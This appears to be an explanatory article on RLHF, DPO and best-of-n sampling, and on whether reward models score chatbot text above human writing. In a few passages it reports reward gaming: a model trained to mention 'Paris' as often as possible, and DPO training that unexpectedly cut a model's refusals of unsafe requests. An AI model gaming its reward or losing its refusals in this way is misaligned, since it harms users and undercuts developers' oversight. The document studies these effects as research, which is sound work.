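# Does preference optimization push model outputs beyond the range of human-written text?

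## How preference training works and what "beyond human writing" can mean

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. To make a chatbot, developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large text corpus, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference optimization then trains it to produce responses that would win a comparison with other responses. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

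The best-known form of preference optimization is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a second program, the reward model, to a collection of comparisons between responses, and it then gives any response a single score. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) reported in *ReMoDetect* that several reward models scored chatbot text higher than human-written text. They took this as a sign that preference training makes models write text "far away from the human-written text data distribution". That conclusion goes beyond the scores, because a text can score high without being far from human writing.

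Not all reward models show the pattern, either. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, ran three ready-made reward models on DetectRL, a benchmark that mixes human texts with texts from GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries. They measured AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen model text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. At 50% the scores do not separate the two groups, at 100% every model text outscores every human text, and below 50% the human text tends to score higher. In tests that varied the subject, the source model and attempts at disguise, one reward model reached 70 to 73%, while the other two stayed between 45 and 51%.

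### One post through the pipeline

In an early RLHF experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize posts from the forum site Reddit, where people often append a short summary to their posts. In one post, for example, a 20-year-old man asks for advice before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and ends by asking what to bring and what to do.

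A base model is poorly suited to this job because it only continues text. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and what looks like a search query. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops. Stiennon and colleagues had to put examples of good summaries before each post to get their base models to summarize at all.

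Supervised fine-tuning removes that need. Stiennon and colleagues trained on over 100,000 posts and the posters' own summaries, raising the probability of each token the human had written. This training gives careless summaries as much weight as careful ones. For the beach post, the fine-tuned model produced "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago", followed by the beach and the same two questions. Chatbots need broader examples, so for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). According to Lambert, the responses for supervised fine-tuning now come mostly from stronger models, which produce better ones at scale than most human writers can.

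A labeler then reads the post and two summaries of it and picks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues gathered almost 65,000 such judgments, on summaries written by several models and by the posters themselves. Ouyang and colleagues instead had labelers rank four to nine responses from their models for each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The choice of pairs matters because, if all the comparisons are between model outputs, the reward model has no direct evidence about how people would rank a human text against a model's, and its score for the human text is an extrapolation. The judgments are also noisy (the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time) and relative. As Lambert points out, the winning answer is only better than the others shown, and all the answers may be wrong.

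To build the reward model, developers take the fine-tuned language model and swap its output layer for one that yields a single number. They fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of a response y. With r₁ and r₂ as short names for the two scores, the formula is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

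Suppose one summary of the beach post scores 1.5 and another 0.5. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeler will pick the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labelers' choices as well as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same prediction as any other pair one point apart. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change any prediction either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), therefore concludes that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A summary that scores 2 is not necessarily better than a cake recipe that scores 1. The zero point is also a convention. Stiennon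 and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both shifted their scores so that the human-written examples averaged zero, so a positive score in their systems means "above the average human example". An average or AUROC that pools many prompts may partly reflect arbitrary offsets between prompts. The cleanest test compares human and model responses to the same prompt.

In the last step the labelers drop out. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in both OpenAI projects one called PPO, makes high-scoring responses more probable. For InstructGPT this ran over about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The quantity that training pushes up is the score minus a penalty:

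$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the reference model from which training started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much more probable those responses are under the trained model than under the reference model, in units called nats. If the reference model gives two possible summaries a probability of 50% each, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. At 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model.

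Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. But the penalty measures distance from the reference model, so if that model learned its style from other models' responses, staying close to it doesn't guarantee staying close to human writing. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the other main method, has the same penalty built in. It trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, using the exact solution of the same objective, in which each response's probability is its probability under the reference model scaled up or down exponentially according to its score.

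After RLHF, the model's summary of the beach post began "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", followed by a request for tips, a mention of nerves and a thank-you. It is 28 words long, compared with 21 in the poster's own summary, and it mentions the cycling. Any attentive reader of the post could have written it, yet labelers preferred this model's summaries to the posters' own in most comparisons.

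### Four claims that are easy to confuse

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open models, argued that a model trained to imitate annotators can write only as well as the best of them, while a model trained on their comparisons of outputs doesn't have this limit. Such a model may find "writing trajectories that even the best annotators may not chart", and people can still judge the result, much as someone who cannot paint can criticize a painting. The claim that preference training takes models beyond human writing can mean four things, each of which needs different evidence: that model text scores higher than human text on average, that it scores higher than nearly all human text, that it is statistically unlike human text, or that it is better than people can write.

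A higher average is the easiest to establish. This requires human and model responses to the same prompts, a reward model, and some control for length, which Stiennon and colleagues found to be a confounder in their comparisons. Human and model text can still overlap a great deal when the model's average is higher. A model that always wrote like the best tenth of the people who answer a given question would comfortably beat the human average, even though a person might have written any of its sentences.

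Showing that model text scores above nearly all human text requires comparing it with the top of the human range, not the middle. Researchers can set a threshold that only 1% of human texts exceed and count how many model texts exceed it. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, an unmodified reward model distinguished GPT-4 text from human text with an AUROC of 79%, but only 16.7% of the GPT-4 texts exceeded that threshold, so the rest scored no higher than some human texts. Because scores are comparable only within a prompt, a strict test would need many human responses to each prompt, including some very good ones, to show where the human range ends.

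Statistical difference from human text can be measured without a reward model, as long as the comparison holds everything else fixed. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a base model and its post-trained counterpart continue the openings of human texts in five genres, from scientific abstracts to fiction, and kept only continuations within 20% of the human one's length. They then measured how much of each continuation's wording also occurs in a large corpus of text from before 2023, and how often AI-text detectors flagged it. On both measures, the post-trained model's continuations were further from human text than the base model's. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) measures predictability instead. Base models assign about the same probability per token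 to human dialogue as to their own output, whereas instruction-tuned models assign a much lower probability to human dialogue than to their own output.

Such differences don't imply quality, since a page of random letters is also very unlike human prose. They can appear in a model's outputs as a group or in individual texts. The imaginary model that writes like the best tenth would differ from people only as a group. A large enough sample of its writing would show that the other nine tenths are missing, but no single text would be out of place among human ones. A claim that model outputs fall outside the range of human writing has to be about individual texts.

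Showing that model text is better than people can write requires human readers who don't know the source to compare it with the best that people can write when they have time and a reason to try. Automatic scores cannot replace those readers. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model judge gave every model-written story a perfect score on several qualities, including originality and creativity. Human evaluators read the same stories without labels and found the human and model sets largely indistinguishable. They saw a significant difference on only two of eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, both in the models' favor. The judge was a general language model, not a reward model fitted to comparisons, but the experiment clearly shows that high automatic scores can occur without a matching advantage for readers.

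### Which human writing

All four claims also depend on whose writing counts as "human". Much of the evidence uses web text, which people wrote for their own purposes and often in a hurry. The man with the beach date, for example, was asking for advice, and his summary was an afterthought. Even more formal references can be easy to beat. When Stiennon and colleagues turned to news articles, their labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the dataset's reference summary, so a model could beat those references just by copying the start of each article.

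Paid annotators' answers are a closer match for chatbot output because the annotators respond to the same prompts and know what the developer wants. But annotators are limited by their skill and the time they have for each answer, and they vary considerably, as *Llama 2* noted of its own annotators.

Expert work is the hardest comparison and the least common. It may also give different results, since the gap in reward scores that Lee and colleagues saw was smaller for biomedical answers by experts than for essays and stories. Expertise also matters in judging. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) found that most of the strong language models of the time barely beat chance at telling better writing from worse. A reward model built for writing quality did better, and when it chose among candidate revisions, nine experienced writers preferred its selections to other model drafts 66% of the time. This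 result does not show how those drafts would compare with the writers' own work.

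## What the mathematics of preference optimization predicts

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If training could reach the true maximum, and the model could represent any probability distribution, the result would follow an exact formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives it in a few lines. For a single prompt x, the goal is to find the model π that achieves

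$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which model is best. The reward term becomes r/β, which equals the logarithm of exp(r/β), so it can move inside the other logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[ \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

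The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), fixes that and gives a proper distribution π*:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Training cannot change Z(x), which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore π*, which gives each response its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

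Suppose the reference model gives two summaries of a post equal probability, and they score 1.5 and 0.5. At β = 1, the better summary becomes e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the other, a split of 73% to 27%. At β = 0.5, the factor is e² and the split is 88% to 12%. At β = 0.1, the worse summary appears about once in 22,000 responses. Adding 100 to both scores would not change these probabilities, because the extra factor also appears in Z(x) and cancels. The arbitrary offsets that make raw scores hard to compare between prompts therefore have no effect here.

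Under this formula, if the reference model π_ref assigns a response zero probability, the optimal policy π* does too, however high the reward. The ideal optimum therefore changes the probabilities of responses the reference model could already produce, but it adds no new ones.

This guarantee is weak because the reference model gives every string of tokens, even a page of random letters, some positive probability. A language model computes the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and each of those comes from a softmax function, whose output is always above zero. Strange text is unlikely under the reference model, but a large enough reward can make up for that. Under the formula, for two responses to end up equally probable, the rarer one needs a reward advantage of β times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. A response that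 is e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times rarer needs an advantage of 100β. At β = 0.5 that is 50 points, which no sensible reward model would give. At β = 0.01 it is one point, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% of labelers would choose the higher-scoring response.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a distribution over texts before any feedback. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence.

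In one of their examples, the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. One could sample from π* without reinforcement learning by drawing a text from the reference model, keeping it with probability exp(r), which is the probability that it is inoffensive, and otherwise discarding it and drawing again. This procedure can only produce texts that the reference model could already produce.

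Without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it among the texts that tie for the highest score. Korbak's blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, shows samples from a model that an earlier team trained with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, yet the model came to mention Paris as often as possible. Filtering the original model's output for the same word would have produced ordinary sentences that mention Paris.

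The size of β determines how literally to take the Bayesian reading. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, training at β = 0.1 is like counting the same evidence ten times. The result still has the form of a posterior, but it reflects much more confidence than the labelers' judgments justify.

### When possible text is too rare to observe

How far reweighting can move a model depends on how the rewards of the reference model's texts vary. Suppose that, for some prompt, they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(r/β) gives

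$$e^{-r^2/2}\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-1/\beta)^2/2}$$

This is the same bell curve, moved up so that the average reward is 1/β instead of 0. The KL divergence from the reference model is 1/(2β²). The table gives these results for four values of β, the AUROC between optimized and reference texts, and the share of optimized texts above a reward threshold that only 1% of reference texts exceed.

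| β | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Reference texts above that average | AUROC | Optimized texts above the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 6 | 76% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 44 (2.3%) | 92% | 37% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 740 | 98% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 1 in 31,600 | 99.8% | 95% |

At β = 0.5, optimized and reference texts are well separated, with an AUROC of 92%, but most optimized texts still fall below the 1% threshold. One reference text in 44 scores above the optimized average, so a sample of a few hundred reference texts would include several as good as a typical optimized one.

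At β = 0.25, by contrast, a sample of 1,000 reference texts has a 97% chance of containing none that reaches the optimized average. A researcher who compared the two sets would see almost no overlap and might conclude that optimization had produced a new kind of text. Yet a sample of 100,000 reference texts should contain about three that reach that average. The optimized model writes only what the reference model could have written, but it routinely writes texts that were extremely rare before optimization. For human writing, too, distinguishing texts this rare from texts outside the human range would take tens of thousands of human answers to the same prompt.

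In the normal example, the average reward equals the square root of twice the KL divergence, so it is linear in the square root of the divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention that an earlier RLHF experiment found roughly this linear relation, and they say their Bayesian account did not yet explain it. The match is suggestive at best, because the experiment tracked a model during training, while the formula describes only the endpoint.

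The example also assumes that there is always a better text further out in the tail, which may not be true of real tasks. If a question has a single correct one-word answer and the reference model already gives it half the time, optimization can at most double that answer's probability, and the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats.

### Picking the best of several samples

The same point holds for best-of-n sampling, a simpler method that requires no training. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so every output is a response that the reference model generated.

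If rewards follow the normal distribution above, the best of 16 samples has an average reward of 1.77. The usual formula for the KL divergence is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16. At the same divergence the ideal optimum would reach an average reward of 1.92, so best-of-n gets most of the possible gain. Matching the average reward of 4 at β = 0.25 would take more than 18,000 draws per response.

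Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, because the better output almost certainly appears within a few draws. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to draw the same response twice, as is usual for long texts.

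Beirami and colleagues also showed that a best-of-n response beats a fresh response from the reference model at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16. This kind of win rate is an AUROC computed on a single prompt, so a high AUROC is compatible with purely human text. If someone collected 16 human answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, the kept answers would score above fresh human answers about 94% of the time.

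### Where real training departs from the ideal

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways preference training can go wrong. The target distribution may be bad, or training may fail to reach it. Both matter here, and problems with the target start with the reference model.

The formula ties the optimum to the reference model, which is usually a supervised fine-tuned model and not a sample of human writing. Any peculiarity of that model carries over to the optimum. Xiao, Li and colleagues argued in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that this happens even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, people are evenly split between coffee and tea, and the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time. The two answers get equal rewards, so the optimum still suggests coffee 80% of the time.

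Even a base model trained only on human text gives some probability to text that nobody would write. Its training objective heavily penalizes giving too little probability to text that people did write, but a model that puts 1% of its probability on inhuman text loses only about 0.01 nats per document. Preference optimization can shrink or increase that 1%, depending on how the reward model scores texts that labelers may never have seen. At β = 0.5, if the inhuman texts score three points lower than the rest, they practically disappear, and the optimized model is closer to human writing than the base model was. If they score three points higher, they make up 80% of the output.

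*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified, mathematically tractable setting. It notes that a small average reward error on ordinary text (the reference distribution) does not by itself guarantee a good optimized model, because the exponential weighting magnifies errors where rewards are high.

Developers may also set β very low or to zero. One commenter on Korbak's post observed that, with appropriate tuning of PPO, the penalty can be removed, since the algorithm already limits how much the model changes at each step. That limit affects how fast the model changes, but not the optimum it moves toward. With β at zero, the optimum is whatever text scores highest, and how far the model moves toward it depends on when the developers stop training. The formula for π* then gives no guarantee about the model's distance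 from the reference model.

### DPO and responses outside the data

DPO aims at the same optimum by a shorter route. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels Z(x) and leaves a loss that developers can minimize directly on the comparisons. For a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, the loss is

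$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred response's term and the rejected response's term. It falls if the preferred response becomes more probable, but it also falls if both become less probable and the rejected response drops faster. In that case the lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't constrain which ones.

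*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a minimal example with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability. This is true of a model that always gives the first response, but also of one that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. Penalized RLHF cannot produce the second model, because the reference model never produces the third response. The paper also proves that every solution of RLHF with a learned reward model minimizes the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false.

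*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) finds the same problem when the reference model gives every response some probability, as a softmax model always does. It considers data in which each response appears in only one comparison, and a model flexible enough to set each probability separately. With only one comparison per response, minimizing the loss means treating the winner as infinitely better than the loser, which requires the loser's probability to go to zero. Nearly all the probability can then go to responses that appear nowhere in the data, leaving almost none for the winners. The value of β changes how fast training approaches such a solution but does not rule it out.

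These theorems describe what the loss permits, which is different from what training does. Xu and colleagues tested small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, and DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied real language models trained on a single prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred answer, each a single token long. The probability of the preferred answer fell in every run. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and variants such as lowercase "yes" took its place. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose.

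The cause is how models represent tokens, as lists of numbers with similar meanings close together. DPO pushes the model in the direction of the preferred answer minus the dispreferred one. If the two are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may point toward a third answer. In one experiment, this effect cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on a standard set of unsafe requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant to make it refuse them.

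Whether DPO pushes outputs beyond human writing depends more on where the probability goes than on the fact that it leaves the comparison data. "Yes" was absent from the comparison of "No" and "Never", but a person could easily write it. Later papers disagree about where the probability usually goes. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a shift toward responses outside the training distribution when the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that in a small Qwen model, part of the probability went to the response the fine-tuned model already favored most, even though it was not one of the preferred responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly describes probability concentrating on outputs in which the 410-million-parameter model Pythia already had high confidence. In the last two cases, DPO strengthened the starting model's existing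 habits rather than moving it toward unfamiliar outputs. However, all these models are small, and an output outside the comparison data could be anything from a paraphrase to nonsense.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to the penalty. It showed that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The solution to this objective gives every response in the data, including the winners, at most 37% of its reference probability if some response outside the data scores at least as high as those in it. This is likely when each prompt has only two responses. The paper's alternative loss strengthens the penalty on a winner as its probability falls.

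Other remedies add a training term that rewards imitating the winning responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that such a term largely counteracts the loss of probability by the end of training, though the probability still dips temporarily. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, removing pairs whose two responses were too similar worked better than adding an imitation term. Fisch and colleagues instead brought back an explicit reward model and trained the language model to match its scores.

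More data would not necessarily bring DPO to the ideal solution either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a model cannot represent that solution exactly, DPO can reverse some preferences and lower the average reward, even with unlimited clean comparisons covering every response.

### Does leaving human text give up a safety property?

Some AI safety researchers value imitation because it limits surprises. A model that imitates people well will mostly do what people do, which our long experience with people helps us predict. These researchers argue that RLHF removes that protection because it rewards whatever scores highly, which may include inventive responses that no demonstrator would have produced and that turn out to be harmful.

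The Bayesian reply is that penalized RLHF still samples from the original distribution, but conditioned on quality, as if a filter kept the better texts. The formula for π* shows that this gives strong protection against responses the reference model rarely produces when the penalty β is large, but almost none when it is small. If the rewards for a prompt span a range of R points, the ideal optimum can make a response at most exp(R/β) times as probable as before. With a range of 5 points and β = 1, this factor is about 150, so a kind of harmful response that the reference model gives once in a billion times would appear at most once in about 7 million. At β = 0.25, the factor is 485 million, and the same kind of response could make up as much as a third of the output, even after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

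Commenters on Korbak's post disagreed more sharply about whether closeness to existing text is worth having at all. One called it "more of a hack" and preferred to build everything that people want, including variety, into the reward. This commenter saw the penalty mainly as a way to keep the model exploring and to stop it from changing faster than the reward model could keep up. Another answered that people may never learn to give good feedback on hard matters such as whether a model is telling the truth, in which case staying near existing data is one of the few defenses against optimizing for bad feedback. Korbak thought the answer depended on what a language model is for, and that closeness to human text may be only a means to an end in a system that makes decisions but valuable in itself in one meant to answer questions from human knowledge.

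The first commenter's position depends on rewards staying accurate under strong optimization, while the Bayesian position requires a reference model worth staying close to. The penalty preserves some likeness to human writers if the reference model learned from their demonstrations. If the model learned from a stronger chatbot's outputs instead, the likeness is to that chatbot, and the original argument for imitation no longer applies without further evidence about how the chatbot behaves.

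## Do reward models score model outputs above human writing?

A model trained on a reward model's scores should do well on that reward model, but its texts may not outscore human writing, and another developer's reward model might rank them quite differently. In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that chatbot texts often outscored human ones even on an outside reward model. They were trying to detect machine-written text and started from a small reward model (435 million parameters) by the open-source project OpenAssistant.

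The test material pairs human and chatbot passages on the same subjects. Three datasets contain about 150 human texts each: answers to biomedical questions from PubMed, news articles, and stories from a Reddit forum where users write from one another's prompts. Three larger datasets contain 1,000 human texts each: more Reddit stories, Reuters news, and academic essays. The chatbots include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, and Gemini Pro.

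The reward model detected GPT-4's stories with an AUROC of 92.8% without further training. The simplest detection score, a text's probability under an ordinary language model, gave 85.5%. Lee and colleagues compare their finding to Go programs, which are trained to win and now often beat human experts. But a Go program is rewarded for winning, while a reward model only predicts what labelers would choose.

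The AUROC for GPT-4 averaged 79.0% across stories, news and PubMed answers, but excluding stories lowers the average to about 72%. The gap also varies a good deal between chatbots, with three-domain averages of 80.9% for Llama 3 70B and 64.1% for Gemini Pro.

Most of the paper's results come from a reward model fine-tuned to score ChatGPT's answers above human ones, so they don't show whether reward models do this without such training. Lee and colleagues trained the model further on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, about 2,200 training examples, always labeling ChatGPT's answer as the preferred one. A penalty limited changes in the model's scores on the original preference data. They also had Llama 3 70B rephrase half the sentences in the human answers, and trained the reward model to rank these hybrids between the human and ChatGPT versions. For GPT-4, the AUROC rose from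 79.0% to 90.5% with the new comparisons alone, to 95.5% with the penalty, and to 97.9% with the hybrids.

This training produces a good detector, but the result is not evidence of what readers prefer, because no reader judged the answers and the training labels record only who wrote each one. The improvement shows that human and GPT-4 texts differ in ways a reward model can easily learn to recognize, and that the model's original scores reflected only part of that difference.

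The same caution applies to the paper's evidence on training methods. The fine-tuned detector averaged 97.3% on texts from Phi-3 medium, which Microsoft trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. It averaged 97.1% on texts from a version of the open model OLMo that had only supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues suggest that models learn human preferences implicitly from instruction data. The detector was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it may instead be recognizing ChatGPT-like prose, which a model can learn from chatbot-written examples. Either way, a model's text can be easy to detect without preference optimization. The paper doesn't report the original reward model's scores for these texts, so it is unclear whether the OLMo texts would outscore human ones on a measure of preference.

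### From AUROC to overlap

An AUROC of 79% may sound like a clear separation, but the two groups still overlap heavily. Suppose that human and model scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that the model's average is d standard deviations higher. The difference between a random model score and a random human score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

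$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 79.0% gives d = √2 × 0.806 = 1.14, and the share of human texts above the model average is 1 − Φ(1.14), or about 13%. The table applies this to the GPT-4 results. It also compares the predicted share of model texts above the highest-scoring 1% of human texts with the share that Lee and colleagues measured.

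| Reward model and texts | AUROC | Shift (standard deviations) | Human texts above model average | Model texts above 1% threshold, predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, three domains | 79.0% | 1.14 | 13% | 12% | 16.7% |
| Original, stories | 92.8% | 2.07 | 2% | 40% | – |
| Fine-tuned, three domains | 97.9% | 2.88 | 0.2% | 71% | 77.0% |

Averaged across the three domains, about one human text in eight scores above the typical GPT-4 text, although nobody selected the human texts for quality. Even for stories, about one in fifty does. The measured shares are close enough to the predictions that assuming a normal distribution is reasonable, but with 150 human texts per domain, the 1% threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring texts.

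The assumption that human and model scores are equally spread is the weaker one. After fine-tuning, human scores varied more than model scores, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the variety of people who wrote the texts. If human scores also had twice the standard deviation of model scores in the original test, an AUROC of 79.0% would mean that 18% of human texts scored above the model average, and an AUROC of 92.8% would mean that 5% did.

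Pooling many prompts can overstate how much the scores of human and model answers to the same prompt overlap, because scores also vary between prompts.

### Other reward models and genres

Lee and colleagues checked their finding on three larger reward models, two built on Google's Gemma and one on Llama 3, but used only stories. All three models scored GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus stories above human ones, and the larger Gemma model separated the groups better than the smaller one.

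Liu and colleagues covered four genres. They tested the OpenAssistant model and two newer reward models from the GRM family, one built on Gemma 2 and the other on Llama 3.2. The table shows the AUROC for each. A figure below 50% means that human texts tend to score higher.

| Genre | OpenAssistant | GRM (Gemma 2, 2B) | GRM (Llama 3.2, 3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 95.5% | 70.2% | 66.1% |
| News | 59.4% | 63.5% | 43.2% |
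| Scientific writing | 58.2% | 33.3% | 45.9% |
| Reviews | 79.3% | 37.3% | 26.7% |
| Average | 73.1% | 51.1% | 45.5% |

All three reward models score model stories higher than human ones, though the two newer reward models do so much less consistently. In the other genres, whether model or human text scores higher depends on the reward model. The 51.1% average is close to even because it combines a clear advantage for model stories with an equally clear advantage for human scientific writing. On reviews, the Llama-based reward model scores the human text higher almost three times in four.

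Some of the benchmark's texts are deliberately disguised, which could hide a gap between chatbot and human scores. On unaltered chatbot texts, the three reward models reached 81.9%, 57.9% and 54.8%, so all three tended to score chatbot text above human text, two of them only slightly. Paraphrasing the chatbot texts cut the OpenAssistant model's figure from 81.9% to 62.2%. In Lee and colleagues' own paraphrasing test, the figure for GPT-4 fell less, from 79.0% to 71.2%. They took this as a sign that the reward depends little on exact wording, but the larger drop on the other benchmark makes that less convincing.

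A reward model can be good at comparing chatbot responses without scoring them higher than human writing. *AutoMetrics* (2025), a paper on automatic evaluation, describes one of the newer reward models, a GRM model with 3 billion parameters, as the best of its size on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response.

The gap also persists in some newer reward models. Liu and colleagues tested three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which were trained on a large collection of preference data, and these scored chatbot text above human text 63 to 71% of the time across the four genres. In another test, where most of the human texts had been paraphrased, slightly perturbed or mixed, the rate for the same models fell to between 31 and 39%. The altered human texts therefore usually outscored the chatbot texts, a result the paper does not explain.

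### An "implicit reward" from two language models

The same study's own detection method separates human and model texts much better. It needs no reward model, only a base model and the instruction-tuned model that its developer made from it. The DPO formula expresses a reward through the probabilities of an optimized model and its reference model. Liu and colleagues apply it to post-training as a whole, with the base model as the reference. They also leave out the prompt, which turns the formula's unknown term into a constant that they can drop:

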